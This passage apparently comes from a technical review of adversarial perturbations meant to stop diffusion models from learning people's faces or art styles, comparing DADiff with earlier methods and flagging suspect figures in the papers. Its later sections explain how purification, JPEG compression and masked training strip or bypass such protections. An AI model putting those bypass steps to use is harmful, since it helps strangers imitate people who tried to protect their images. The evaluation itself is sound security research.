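The LoRA and Textual Inversion results may be based on very few pictures. The FDFRs for every method in that experiment are multiples of 1/32 rounded to two decimals, which suggests 32 pictures per condition, perhaps one for each person. If so, DADiff beats DisDiff under LoRA by a single picture, 10 failures against 9, and the 95% confidence interval for DADiff's 0.31 runs from about 0.18 to 0.49. The abstract nevertheless claims improvements of roughly 10% to 30% that include other training methods. Ye and colleagues leave this experiment out of the journal version, whose abstract no longer claims an improvement on other training methods.

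### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

The protector may also guess the wrong model. Tang and colleagues computed perturbations on v1.4, v1.5 and v2.1 and tested each set on all three. Each cell shows DADiff's average FDFR, with the best earlier method's in brackets. AdvDM was not in this comparison.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on v1.4 | Tested on v1.5 | Tested on v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
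| v1.4 | 0.94 (0.48) | 0.86 (0.61) | 0.64 (0.59) |
| v1.5 | 0.93 (0.39) | 0.93 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.79) |
| v2.1 | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.72 (0.70) |

DADiff's large leads are all on v1.4 and v1.5. On v2.1 it leads by only 2 to 5 points, even when the perturbations are computed on v2.1 itself, and DisDiff's perturbations from v1.4 distort v2.1's pictures slightly more than DADiff's do, as measured by BRISQUE (43.33 against 40.42). Transferring perturbations between v1.4 and v1.5 is an easy test because the two models are so alike. DADiff loses up to 30 points in the harder transfers between v1.x and v2.1.

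Some of these figures are odd. SimAC's perturbations from v1.5 score 0.04 on v1.4, a nearly identical model, but 0.79 on v2.1, a much less similar one. Perturbations from v1.5 also seem to work better on v2.1 (0.81) than perturbations made for v2.1 (0.72). The second oddity may come from a mix-up of tables. The paper's main text has a smaller comparison, which averages two prompts on VGGFace2 alone, and its v1.5-to-v2.1 results for Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff and the unprotected photographs match the ones here to the last decimal. Two different averages are very unlikely to match exactly, so the 0.81 probably comes from the smaller test and isn't comparable with the figures around it.

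### Paintings and unrelated prompts

The journal version adds a test on artistic style. Ye and colleagues taught the model 15 styles from the WikiArt collection, each under the keyword "sks". With the expected keyword, DADiff raised FID from 342 to 637, compared with 555 for the best earlier method, though SimAC did slightly better on BRISQUE. When the keyword was "asdf" instead, DADiff's BRISQUE score fell from 53.6 to 19.5, not far above the 11.1 of unprotected training. Its FID stayed high at 577, with Anti-DreamBooth close behind at 566. So when the keyword changes, the generated pictures still differ from the original style but look much less damaged.

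Ye and colleagues also checked whether training on protected photographs ruins the stranger's model for other uses. They gave a customised model four prompts without the keyword, including "a photo of a landscape" and "a photo of a person", and the pictures looked as good as the original model's. They show examples but give no scores. If the examples are typical, the stranger's model works normally unless the prompt contains the keyword.

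### Which part of the method does the work

Tang and colleagues tested what each part of DADiff contributes by removing the losses and the 25-timestep update in turn. They averaged the results over all 32 people and five prompts on v1.5.

| Version | FDFR | ISM | BRISQUE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error only | 0.59 | 0.09 | 34.21 | 430.10 |
| Attention losses only | 0.22 | 0.23 | 28.36 | 355.61 |
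| Denoising error and cross-attention loss | 0.66 | 0.09 | 33.90 | 449.65 |
| Denoising error and self-attention loss | 0.81 | 0.08 | 34.86 | 451.48 |
| Everything | 0.93 | 0.06 | 40.59 | 464.56 |
| Everything, one timestep per update | 0.32 | 0.19 | 25.03 | 372.65 |

Only the cross-attention loss uses the adversarial vector. Adding this loss to the denoising error raises FDFR by 7 points, and adding it when the self-attention loss is already present raises FDFR by 12. The self-attention loss adds 22 points without the cross-attention loss and 27 with it. The text-level attack therefore helps, but less than half as much as the self-attention loss.

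Reducing the 25 timesteps to one lowers the score by 61 points, more than removing both attention losses does. With one timestep, the method scores 0.32, below DisDiff's 0.62 and slightly below Anti-DreamBooth's 0.37, even though it still uses the adversarial vector and every loss.

Tang and colleagues did not run a version with the denoising error alone and one timestep per update. Anti-DreamBooth's score can stand in for it, which gives a fuller comparison (assuming that their denoising-error-only version kept the 25 timesteps):

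| Losses | One timestep per update | 25 timesteps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising error only | 0.37 (Anti-DreamBooth) | 0.59 |
| Denoising error and both attention losses | 0.32 | 0.93 |

The attention losses add 34 points with 25 timesteps but bring no benefit with one, so they seem to need the averaging over timesteps to be useful. This fits the steadier loss curves that Tang and colleagues found with 25 timesteps. Anti-DreamBooth is an imperfect stand-in because it trains its surrogate a little differently. Its average is also 0.49 rather than 0.37 when calculated from the individual scores, and using 0.49 would make the interaction between timesteps and attention losses even stronger.

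Ye and colleagues also tested other numbers of timesteps. The FDFR was 0.90 with ten timesteps, 0.93 with 25 and 1.00 with 50. Ten timesteps therefore achieve most of the gain with 40% of the standard version's gradient computation.

Ye and colleagues also varied the weight of the attention gradient relative to the denoising error. FDFR was 0.918 at a weight of 0.1, 0.930 at the standard 0.4 and 1.000 at 0.8. The standard weight is therefore not the best for hiding faces, but they chose it as a compromise because FID, which they take as a sign of pixel-level damage, was highest at 0.1. With a weight of zero, which leaves only the denoising error, FDFR was 0.59. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 thus appears to add about 33 percentage points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds about one. Such a threshold is possible, but surprising enough to justify a repeat run.

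### Putting another vector in its place

The ablation does not show whether the vector has to be adversarial. Steering cross-attention towards almost any unusual target might spoil training just as well, which would make the 500 iterations spent raising the denoising error unnecessary. The journal version, unlike the preprint, tests this by replacing the vector with either random Gaussian numbers or zeros.

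| Target for the cross-attention loss | FDFR | ISM | BRISQUE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial vector | 0.61 | 0.12 | 34.21 | 430.10 |
| Random vector | 0.69 | 0.13 | 35.05 | 422.35 |
| Zero vector | 0.63 | 0.10 | 34.13 | 433.02 |
| Adversarial vector | 0.93 | 0.06 | 40.59 | 464.56 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the optimised vector carries useful adversarial information that a random one lacks. The 24-point gap between the two is the best evidence for this in either version of the paper.

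But all three substitutes score below 0.81, the result for the denoising error and self-attention loss without any cross-attention loss. Taken at face value, a random target makes the protection 12 points worse than no target, while the adversarial vector makes it 12 points better, so half of the 24-point gap would be harm done by the random vector. This is plausible, because a useless target still affects how the pixels change and competes with the losses that work.

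The result of 0.63 for the zero vector is harder to explain. A conditioning vector of zeros makes every value row zero, so the layer's output is zero for any photograph. Cosine similarity with zero is undefined, and software that returns zero in this case passes no gradient back. The cross-attention loss would then have no effect, and the result should be about 0.81. Stable Diffusion's layers add a constant after the attention step. If Ye and colleagues measure the output after that point, the target would be this constant for every photograph, but they don't say where they measure it.

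The row without an adversarial vector has the same BRISQUE and FID as the denoising-error-only version, but its other scores differ. Either both rows describe the same run and some of the numbers are wrong, or someone copied two values from one table to the other. If the row also leaves out the self-attention loss, comparing against it doesn't isolate the vector's effect, and 0.81 is the better baseline.

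A stronger control would use the text encoder's ordinary output for an unrelated caption, such as "a bowl of soup". The network is trained on vectors of this kind, but this one would not match the photograph. Another would be a random change of the same size as the attack's. Random Gaussian numbers differ from the adversarial vector in both size and direction, and Ye and colleagues do not give their scale. Without either control, about 12 points is a reasonable estimate of what the text stage adds, though some of that may come from the target being unusual rather than optimised.

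### Time per photograph

The comparisons with earlier methods do not hold the amount of computation equal. Ye and colleagues timed the methods on one NVIDIA A800 graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 155.5 |
| DisDiff | 172.3 |
| SimAC | 174.5 |
| DADiff | 2,328.3 |

DADiff takes nearly 39 minutes per photograph, about 15 times as long as Anti-DreamBooth, so four photographs take about two and a half hours instead of ten minutes. The ratio is lower than the 25-fold difference in timesteps per update, probably because both methods also spend time training the surrogate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the running time limits practical use and say they wanted to see how effective such a method could be before making it faster.

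A fair comparison would also give DisDiff and SimAC 25 timesteps per update. Summing gradients over timesteps doesn't depend on adversarial vectors, so any method that uses PGD on the denoising error could adopt it. Another test would run DADiff with one timestep per update for 7,500 updates, to separate the benefit of summing gradients from that of computing more of them. Without such tests, the scores show that DADiff protects better than the earlier methods as published, but not that it protects better for the same computing time.

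### Reruns by other groups

Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a rerun of DADiff. Ye, Chen and Wang's *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* compares eight protection methods on portraits and artworks. The eight include AdvDM, SimAC and the alternating scheme from Anti-DreamBooth, but not DADiff. *DLADiff* (2025) presents a separate method, despite the similar name, and compares it with Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff and Anti-Diffusion. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes baselines that include PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak, each based on its developers' code.

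That last condition may be why DADiff is left out, since the paper links to no code and leaves several settings unclear. The running time may also deter other groups. Perturbing the 128 photographs of the original test would take about 83 hours on one A800 at the published speed, before any DreamBooth training to test the protection.

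## Whether the protection survives cleaning, other training methods and newer models

DADiff's published tests assume that a stranger trains on the protected photographs exactly as the owner posted them. The stranger can also clean them first, train in a way that avoids the perturbation, or use a model that works differently from Stable Diffusion v1.5.

### How purification works

Purification means processing a protected image to remove its perturbation. The simplest tools are filters from free image-processing software. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those that are close and similar in colour, so it smooths speckle but keeps edges sharp. A guided filter can then restore some of the structure, using the unfiltered photograph as a guide.

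DiffPure instead cleans the protected photograph with a pretrained diffusion model. It adds some noise to the photograph, as in training, and the model then removes the noise step by step. The model learned from ordinary photographs, so it fills in ordinary detail where the noise has hidden the perturbation.

A common setting adds the noise of timestep 50 out of 1,000. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this gives the photograph a weight of 0.985 and the noise a weight of 0.17, or about 22 of the usual 255 colour levels. DADiff's perturbation can change a colour value by at most 6 levels, or 13 if its limit refers to the other colour scale. The added noise is therefore typically larger than the perturbation at each pixel, but the face stays easy to see. Broad patterns should survive better than fine ones, because the noise averages out over many pixels.

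GrIDPure adapts DiffPure to larger pictures. It cuts a photograph into overlapping squares of 256 × 256 pixels, cleans each one lightly, averages the overlaps and repeats this many times. Each round blends the new result with the previous one, which preserves more detail than a single heavy cleaning.

The photograph's owner is at a disadvantage. The perturbation has to stay faint, but a stranger's cleaned copy only has to be good enough for training. The stranger can also try several cleaning methods after downloading the photograph, and the owner can no longer change that copy.

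### Four protections before and after cleaning

*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the protection methods Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC, DisDiff and HF-ADB against the two filters, DiffPure and GrIDPure. It did not test DADiff. HF-ADB puts stronger perturbations into the fine detail of a picture, on the theory that they are harder to remove there. The protector knew the model, Stable Diffusion v2.1, and the training caption. The perturbation limit and step size were numerically the same as DADiff's.

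The table gives results for the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person", with 30 pictures per condition. Each cell shows the share of pictures without a detectable face (FDFR), with the likeness of the detected faces (ISM) in brackets. A model trained on unprotected photographs scored 0.13 (0.44).

| Protection | No cleaning | Two filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.90 (0.19) | 0.30 (0.31) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.41) |
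| SimAC | 1.00 (none) | 0.13 (0.45) | 0.23 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| DisDiff | 0.87 (0.21) | 0.17 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.45) | 0.13 (0.48) |
| HF-ADB | 0.13 (0.45) | 0.10 (0.43) | 0.17 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.44) |

After DiffPure, the likeness is as high for every method as it is with unprotected photographs. Anti-DreamBooth keeps a little of its effect after the filters, since the likeness stays at 0.31 and the pictures still have a poor BRISQUE score. HF-ADB's ripples tend to persist through cleaning, as intended, but Chen and colleagues found that they hardly protected the person even before cleaning. Adding the same kind of perturbation to SimAC didn't help either, because DiffPure reduced the combination's FDFR from 0.87 to zero.

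This table covers one person, and the scores vary widely between people. With the plain photo prompt, SimAC's FDFR before cleaning was 0.03 for this person and 0.97 for another. Chen and colleagues argue against averaging over people for that reason, but an average over many people, reported with its spread, would have shown how much protection a typical user loses. Cleaning weakened the protection for both people. For the second, DiffPure reduced FDFR from 0.97 to zero and raised the likeness from 0.48 to 0.73.

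DiffPure took about 4 seconds and 4 GB of graphics memory to clean each photograph. DADiff needs almost 39 minutes on a similar processor to protect one, more than 500 times as long. Its perturbation comes from the same kind of sign-based updates under a similar limit, and its objective does not account for cleaning, so the protection would probably lose much of its effect too, though only a test could show how much.

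### Attacking the cleaner

One response is to design the perturbation to survive purification. The obvious way is to include the cleaner in the optimisation and search for a perturbation that still spoils training after cleaning. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain why this is hard in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. Gradients would have to pass through every denoising step of every cleaning round. The cleaner also adds fresh noise each time, and its outputs for one photograph differ from each other by far more than the protected photograph differs from the clean one.

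Their method, AntiPure, instead tries to make the cleaner damage the photograph:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\omega}\;\lVert \mathrm{Pure}(x_0+\delta)-(x_0+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

In practice, PGD raises three quantities computed on the cleaner's network. The first is the denoising error, at only the low timesteps that the cleaner uses. The second is the amount of very fine detail in the network's estimate of the clean image, measured separately in small patches. The third compares two noise estimates for the same noisy image, one with the correct timestep $t$ and one with a wrong timestep $t_{\mathrm{err}}$:

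$$L_{\mathrm{err}}=-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{\mathrm{err}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2$$

Raising this brings the two estimates together, so the network is less able to distinguish an image that needs heavy denoising from one that needs little.

A model that cleans protected photographs is harder to attack than Stable Diffusion. Nobody fine-tunes it on the protected photograph, so the perturbation can't corrupt its weights. It starts from a mostly intact photograph, which determines the layout. It also works directly on pixels, without the image encoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

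Yang, Cao and colleagues applied the Anti-DreamBooth attack to the latent rather than the pixels and fine-tuned a model on the result. The model learned the altered pictures quite faithfully, with little of the usual distortion. Much of the damage from pixel attacks may therefore come from the encoder magnifying small changes, and not from a weakness in the denoising network.

One comparison tested AntiPure against AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, but not DADiff, on 50 people from each of two face collections. After 40 iterations of GrIDPure and then DreamBooth training, AntiPure gave the lowest likeness on both collections. It scored 0.61 on CelebA-HQ, where the earlier methods scored 0.64 to 0.67, and 0.55 on VGGFace2, where they scored 0.59 to 0.61. In a separate CelebA-HQ experiment that varied the amount of cleaning, training on unprotected, uncleaned photographs gave a likeness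 of 0.69 and an FID of 37.

| GrIDPure iterations | Anti-DreamBooth, ISM | AntiPure, ISM | Anti-DreamBooth, FID | AntiPure, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 125 | 54 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 85 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 81 | 69 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 77 | 78 |

More cleaning weakens Anti-DreamBooth's protection and strengthens AntiPure's, as expected, since AntiPure attacks the cleaner. After light cleaning, Anti-DreamBooth protects better than AntiPure.

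At its best, AntiPure lowers the likeness by only about an eighth. Yang, Cao and colleagues accept that it may not hide a person's identity, and aim instead to leave flaws that let people recognise the picture as fake. That might help against a forged news photograph, but much less against someone who only wants a recognisable face. The comparisons do not include unprotected photographs put through the same cleaner, so some of the flaws may come from the cleaning itself. The person protecting a photograph also needs the weights of the cleaning model, so AntiPure may not work against someone who uses a different cleaner.

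### From poisoned pixels to a learned embedding

In DADiff, an optimised text vector shapes the perturbation of a photograph. In Textual Inversion, a perturbation of the photographs can instead damage a token embedding, because the method learns the embedding from them. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

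They first needed to see which parts of a picture an embedding affects. Maps of cross-attention show this poorly, because the text encoder has already mixed information between tokens. So they replaced the learned embedding $v$ with random embeddings $v'$ from the dictionary and measured, at each location, how much the noise estimate changed:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{v'}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v'))\rVert^2$$

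Training on clean photographs made the object stand out more clearly on these maps, while training on poisoned ones produced noisy maps that spread far beyond the object, especially at low and middle timesteps.

**Timesteps.** Near the highest timestep, the input is almost pure noise, so the network can return it nearly unchanged with little error. Near timestep zero, the input contains almost no noise to estimate, and the best guess is close to zero regardless of the text. The error there is large, but changing the embedding barely affects it. Most learning therefore happens between these extremes, roughly below timestep 600. An attack that raises the average error over all timesteps has most of its effect in the same range. Styborski and colleagues compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images and found that the poison raised the error at low and middle timesteps but not at high ones.

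DADiff may have the same bias, because timesteps with large gradients count for more in its pixel updates.

**Image regions.** The attack adds up the error over the whole picture, and the perturbation limit applies to each colour value separately, so nothing confines the perturbation to the object. During training on clean photographs, the error decreases mainly within the object. On poisoned ones, it decreases by the same proportion inside and outside the object, so the embedding also learns the perturbation in the background.

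### Training around the perturbation

Styborski and colleagues turned these findings into a training method called Safe-Zone Training, which has three parts.

1. Compress each photograph as a JPEG at quality 25, which discards much of the fine detail.
2. Train only at timesteps of 500 and above.
3. Count the error only on the object and a margin of 16 pixels around it.

PGD pushes most colour values towards the upper or lower limit, so a histogram of the perturbation has two peaks. After JPEG compression, the histogram has a single peak near zero, as it would for ordinary random errors.

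With a mask $M$ that is 1 around the object and 0 elsewhere, the training objective becomes

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{t\ge500,\,z,\,y,\,\epsilon}\;\lVert(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v)))\odot M\rVert_2^2$$

They tested it on CustomConcept101, a collection of 101 subjects, with six kinds of poison. They scored the results by DINOv2 similarity, which compares the features of generated pictures with those of the clean training photographs. Higher values mean the embedding captured the subject better.

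| Countermeasure | Clean photographs | AdvDM | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Regeneration with Stable Diffusion | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| JPEG only | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Timesteps of 600 and above only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mask only | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and timesteps of 600 and above | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
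| JPEG and mask | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Safe-Zone Training on poisoned photographs gives the same score as ordinary training on clean ones. JPEG compression, which is quick and easy, recovers almost two thirds of the score lost to poisoning on its own. Restricting the timesteps helps against AdvDM but makes several other poisons more damaging, so its average effect is close to zero. It becomes useful when the photographs are compressed first, mostly for people who don't want to prepare a mask.

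Purification with diffusion models works badly here, although it worked well against DreamBooth protections. Regeneration may fail because it uses Stable Diffusion itself, so the poisoned photograph passes through the encoder that the poison disturbs. PDMPure works on pixels and gives about 0.24 for all photographs, including clean ones, so it probably destroys detail that the embedding needs.

Stopping training early doesn't avoid the poison's effect. With AdvDM on a smaller collection of ten subjects, the score was about 0.1 after both 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

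The same ten subjects also allow a comparison between models and training methods. All the poisons came from v1.5.

| Model and training method | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, Safe-Zone Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5, Textual Inversion | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| v2.1, Textual Inversion | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| SDXL, Textual Inversion | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| v1.5, LoRA | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| v1.5, Custom Diffusion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

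The poisons affect LoRA much less than Textual Inversion, which is consistent with DADiff's weak result with LoRA. The exception is an attack on the image encoder alone, which lowers LoRA's score to 0.11. Custom Diffusion, which trains a new token embedding and the cross-attention weights, normally crops and rescales its training pictures and computes the error only over the area the picture covers. With that option on, the poisons had almost no effect.

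On SDXL, the poisons barely work even without a countermeasure, and Styborski and colleagues are unsure why. SDXL has a retrained image encoder, so perturbations that rely on the old encoder may lose their effect, but nobody has isolated this cause. DADiff's published tests stop at v2.1, where the poisons in this study also transferred well, so those tests are little evidence that DADiff would work on SDXL.

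### When protection helps the editor

A stranger who only wants to edit a photograph doesn't need to train a model. They can give the photograph and an instruction to an image-to-image model, which adds noise to the photograph and then removes the noise, guided by the text. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one that developed DADiff, tested such edits in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* They found that edits of protected photographs often followed the instruction more closely than edits of clean ones.

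They edited more than 8,000 captioned photographs with Stable Diffusion v1.5, with and without protection by PhotoGuard. Some instructions changed a few words of the original caption, and others described an unrelated scene. Two automatic measures scored how well each result matched its instruction. When the instruction was close to the original caption, the protected version matched at least as well as the unprotected one in 54% of cases on one measure and 62% on the other. For unrelated instructions, the figures were 62% and 68%. For instructions to change the artistic style, they were 78% and 68%. For Mist and Glaze, two methods for protecting artworks, the figures on paintings were only 54% to 57%.

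Tang, Ayambem and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise. The protected photograph has a noisier latent at every step, and the model replaces noisy areas with new content that follows the text. When they repeated the test with plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 colour levels, the match with the instruction again improved on average, so the effect does not require the adversarial pattern.

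But an edit can match the text more closely even when the protection has worked. If the instruction is "a man in a courtroom" and the result shows a convincing courtroom with somebody else in it, the person in the photograph is safer. The two measures would count this as a better edit because they compare the result with the instruction and not with the original photograph. The paper's example pictures do keep content from the originals, but measuring likeness would make the argument much stronger. Several of the percentages are also not far above the 50% expected if protection made no difference. The experiments cover one model and three protection methods, and they test editing but not customisation.

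### Transformers that read text and pictures together

DADiff relies on the U-Net's separate layers for cross-attention and self-attention, and uses a different loss for each. FLUX and similar models use a transformer with no such separation. They place the text tokens and image tokens in one long sequence, and each attention layer lets all of them exchange information. An editing model such as FLUX.1 Kontext adds a third group for the photograph that the user supplies:

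$$Z=[Z_{\mathrm{text}};\;Z_{\mathrm{target}};\;Z_{\mathrm{photo}}]$$

DADiff's cross-attention loss would have to be redefined for joint layers. It could compare a joint layer's outputs at the image positions, but those outputs also depend on attention between image tokens. The text tokens also change from layer to layer because they take in information from the image. This could help an attack, since a perturbation can then change both how much attention each text token receives and the values it supplies, whereas in a U-Net it changes only the attention.

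In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried the familiar approach of using PGD on the photograph to raise the model's prediction error, this time on FLUX.1 Kontext. This model predicts the difference between noise and image rather than the noise alone, but the idea is the same. The edited pictures were somewhat blurred and their lighting changed, but the person stayed recognisable. When the researchers instead manually blocked attention from the new picture to the supplied photograph, the model ignored the photograph and generated the picture from the text alone.

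Their method, DeContext, tries to get the same result with faint changes to the photograph. Let $A_{qk}$ be the attention that position $q$ in the new picture gives to token $k$. The photograph's average share is

$$r=\operatorname*{mean}_{q}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{photo}}A_{qk}$$

where the sum runs over the photograph's tokens, and the mean covers all positions in the new picture, all attention heads and all the transformer blocks under attack. PGD raises $1-r$ for 800 steps, drawing one of 60 editing instructions and new noise each time.

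It uses only timesteps from 980 to 1,000, because the supplied photograph has the most influence at the start of generation. Textual Inversion learns at the opposite end of the range, so a perturbation suited to one use may do little against the other. The choice of layers also matters. Attacking the first 25 or so of the model's 38 later-stage blocks reduced the likeness to 0.13, while attacking all 19 earlier-stage blocks left it at 0.52.

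| Photograph given to FLUX.1 Kontext | VGGFace2, ISM | CelebA-HQ, ISM |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| PGD on the prediction error | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeContext, limit 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| DeContext, limit 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

These results are for the prompt "a photo of this person". The detector found a face in every picture from DeContext's standard version, so the model was drawing clear portraits of other people. That version's limit is 0.10, numerically twice DADiff's. With a limit of 0.05, about half the likeness remains. DeContext also reduced the likeness from 0.62 to 0.13 on Step1X-Edit, another transformer-based editor.

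Shen and colleagues call earlier protections useless on such models, but in their comparison they tested Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and another U-Net method only with DreamBooth. They didn't give the same protected photographs to FLUX.1 Kontext. The failed PGD attack is better evidence for their claim because it ran on the transformer itself.

DeContext is weaker against instructions that change the whole scene. When the instruction was to turn a portrait into a mountain climb, the model's attention to the photograph was already low, so reducing it further had little effect and the edited image preserved the person's identity. Shen and colleagues do not test DeContext against purification or JPEG compression, and they leave protection against unknown models to future work.

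### Customisation without fine-tuning

Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext also remove the fine-tuning that DADiff depends on. They work from a single reference photograph and keep their weights fixed, so the perturbation has to disrupt the image during editing. Yang, Cao and colleagues found that perturbations lowered the quality of some edits made with MasaCtrl, an editing method that needs no training, but did much less damage than they do through fine-tuning.

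*DLADiff*, the similarly named method from November 2025, uses one layer of protection against fine-tuning and another against generation from a reference photograph, both of which must fit within the same faint perturbation.

None of the experiments described here optimises a conditioning vector to ruin the pictures that FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 or a later model generates. Park's work on FLUX.1-dev adjusted the text input to reproduce a picture, and DeContext changes only pixels. The mathematics doesn't rule out the attack, since one can compute the gradient of a transformer's prediction error with respect to its text tokens. PGD's failure on FLUX.1 Kontext doesn't show that the attack would fail too, because pixels may change only slightly, while a vector may change without limit. That failure is more discouraging for DADiff's second stage, whose main objective is to raise the prediction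 error by changing pixels. However, the PGD experiment concerned editing, and fine-tuning FLUX on perturbed photographs could turn out differently.
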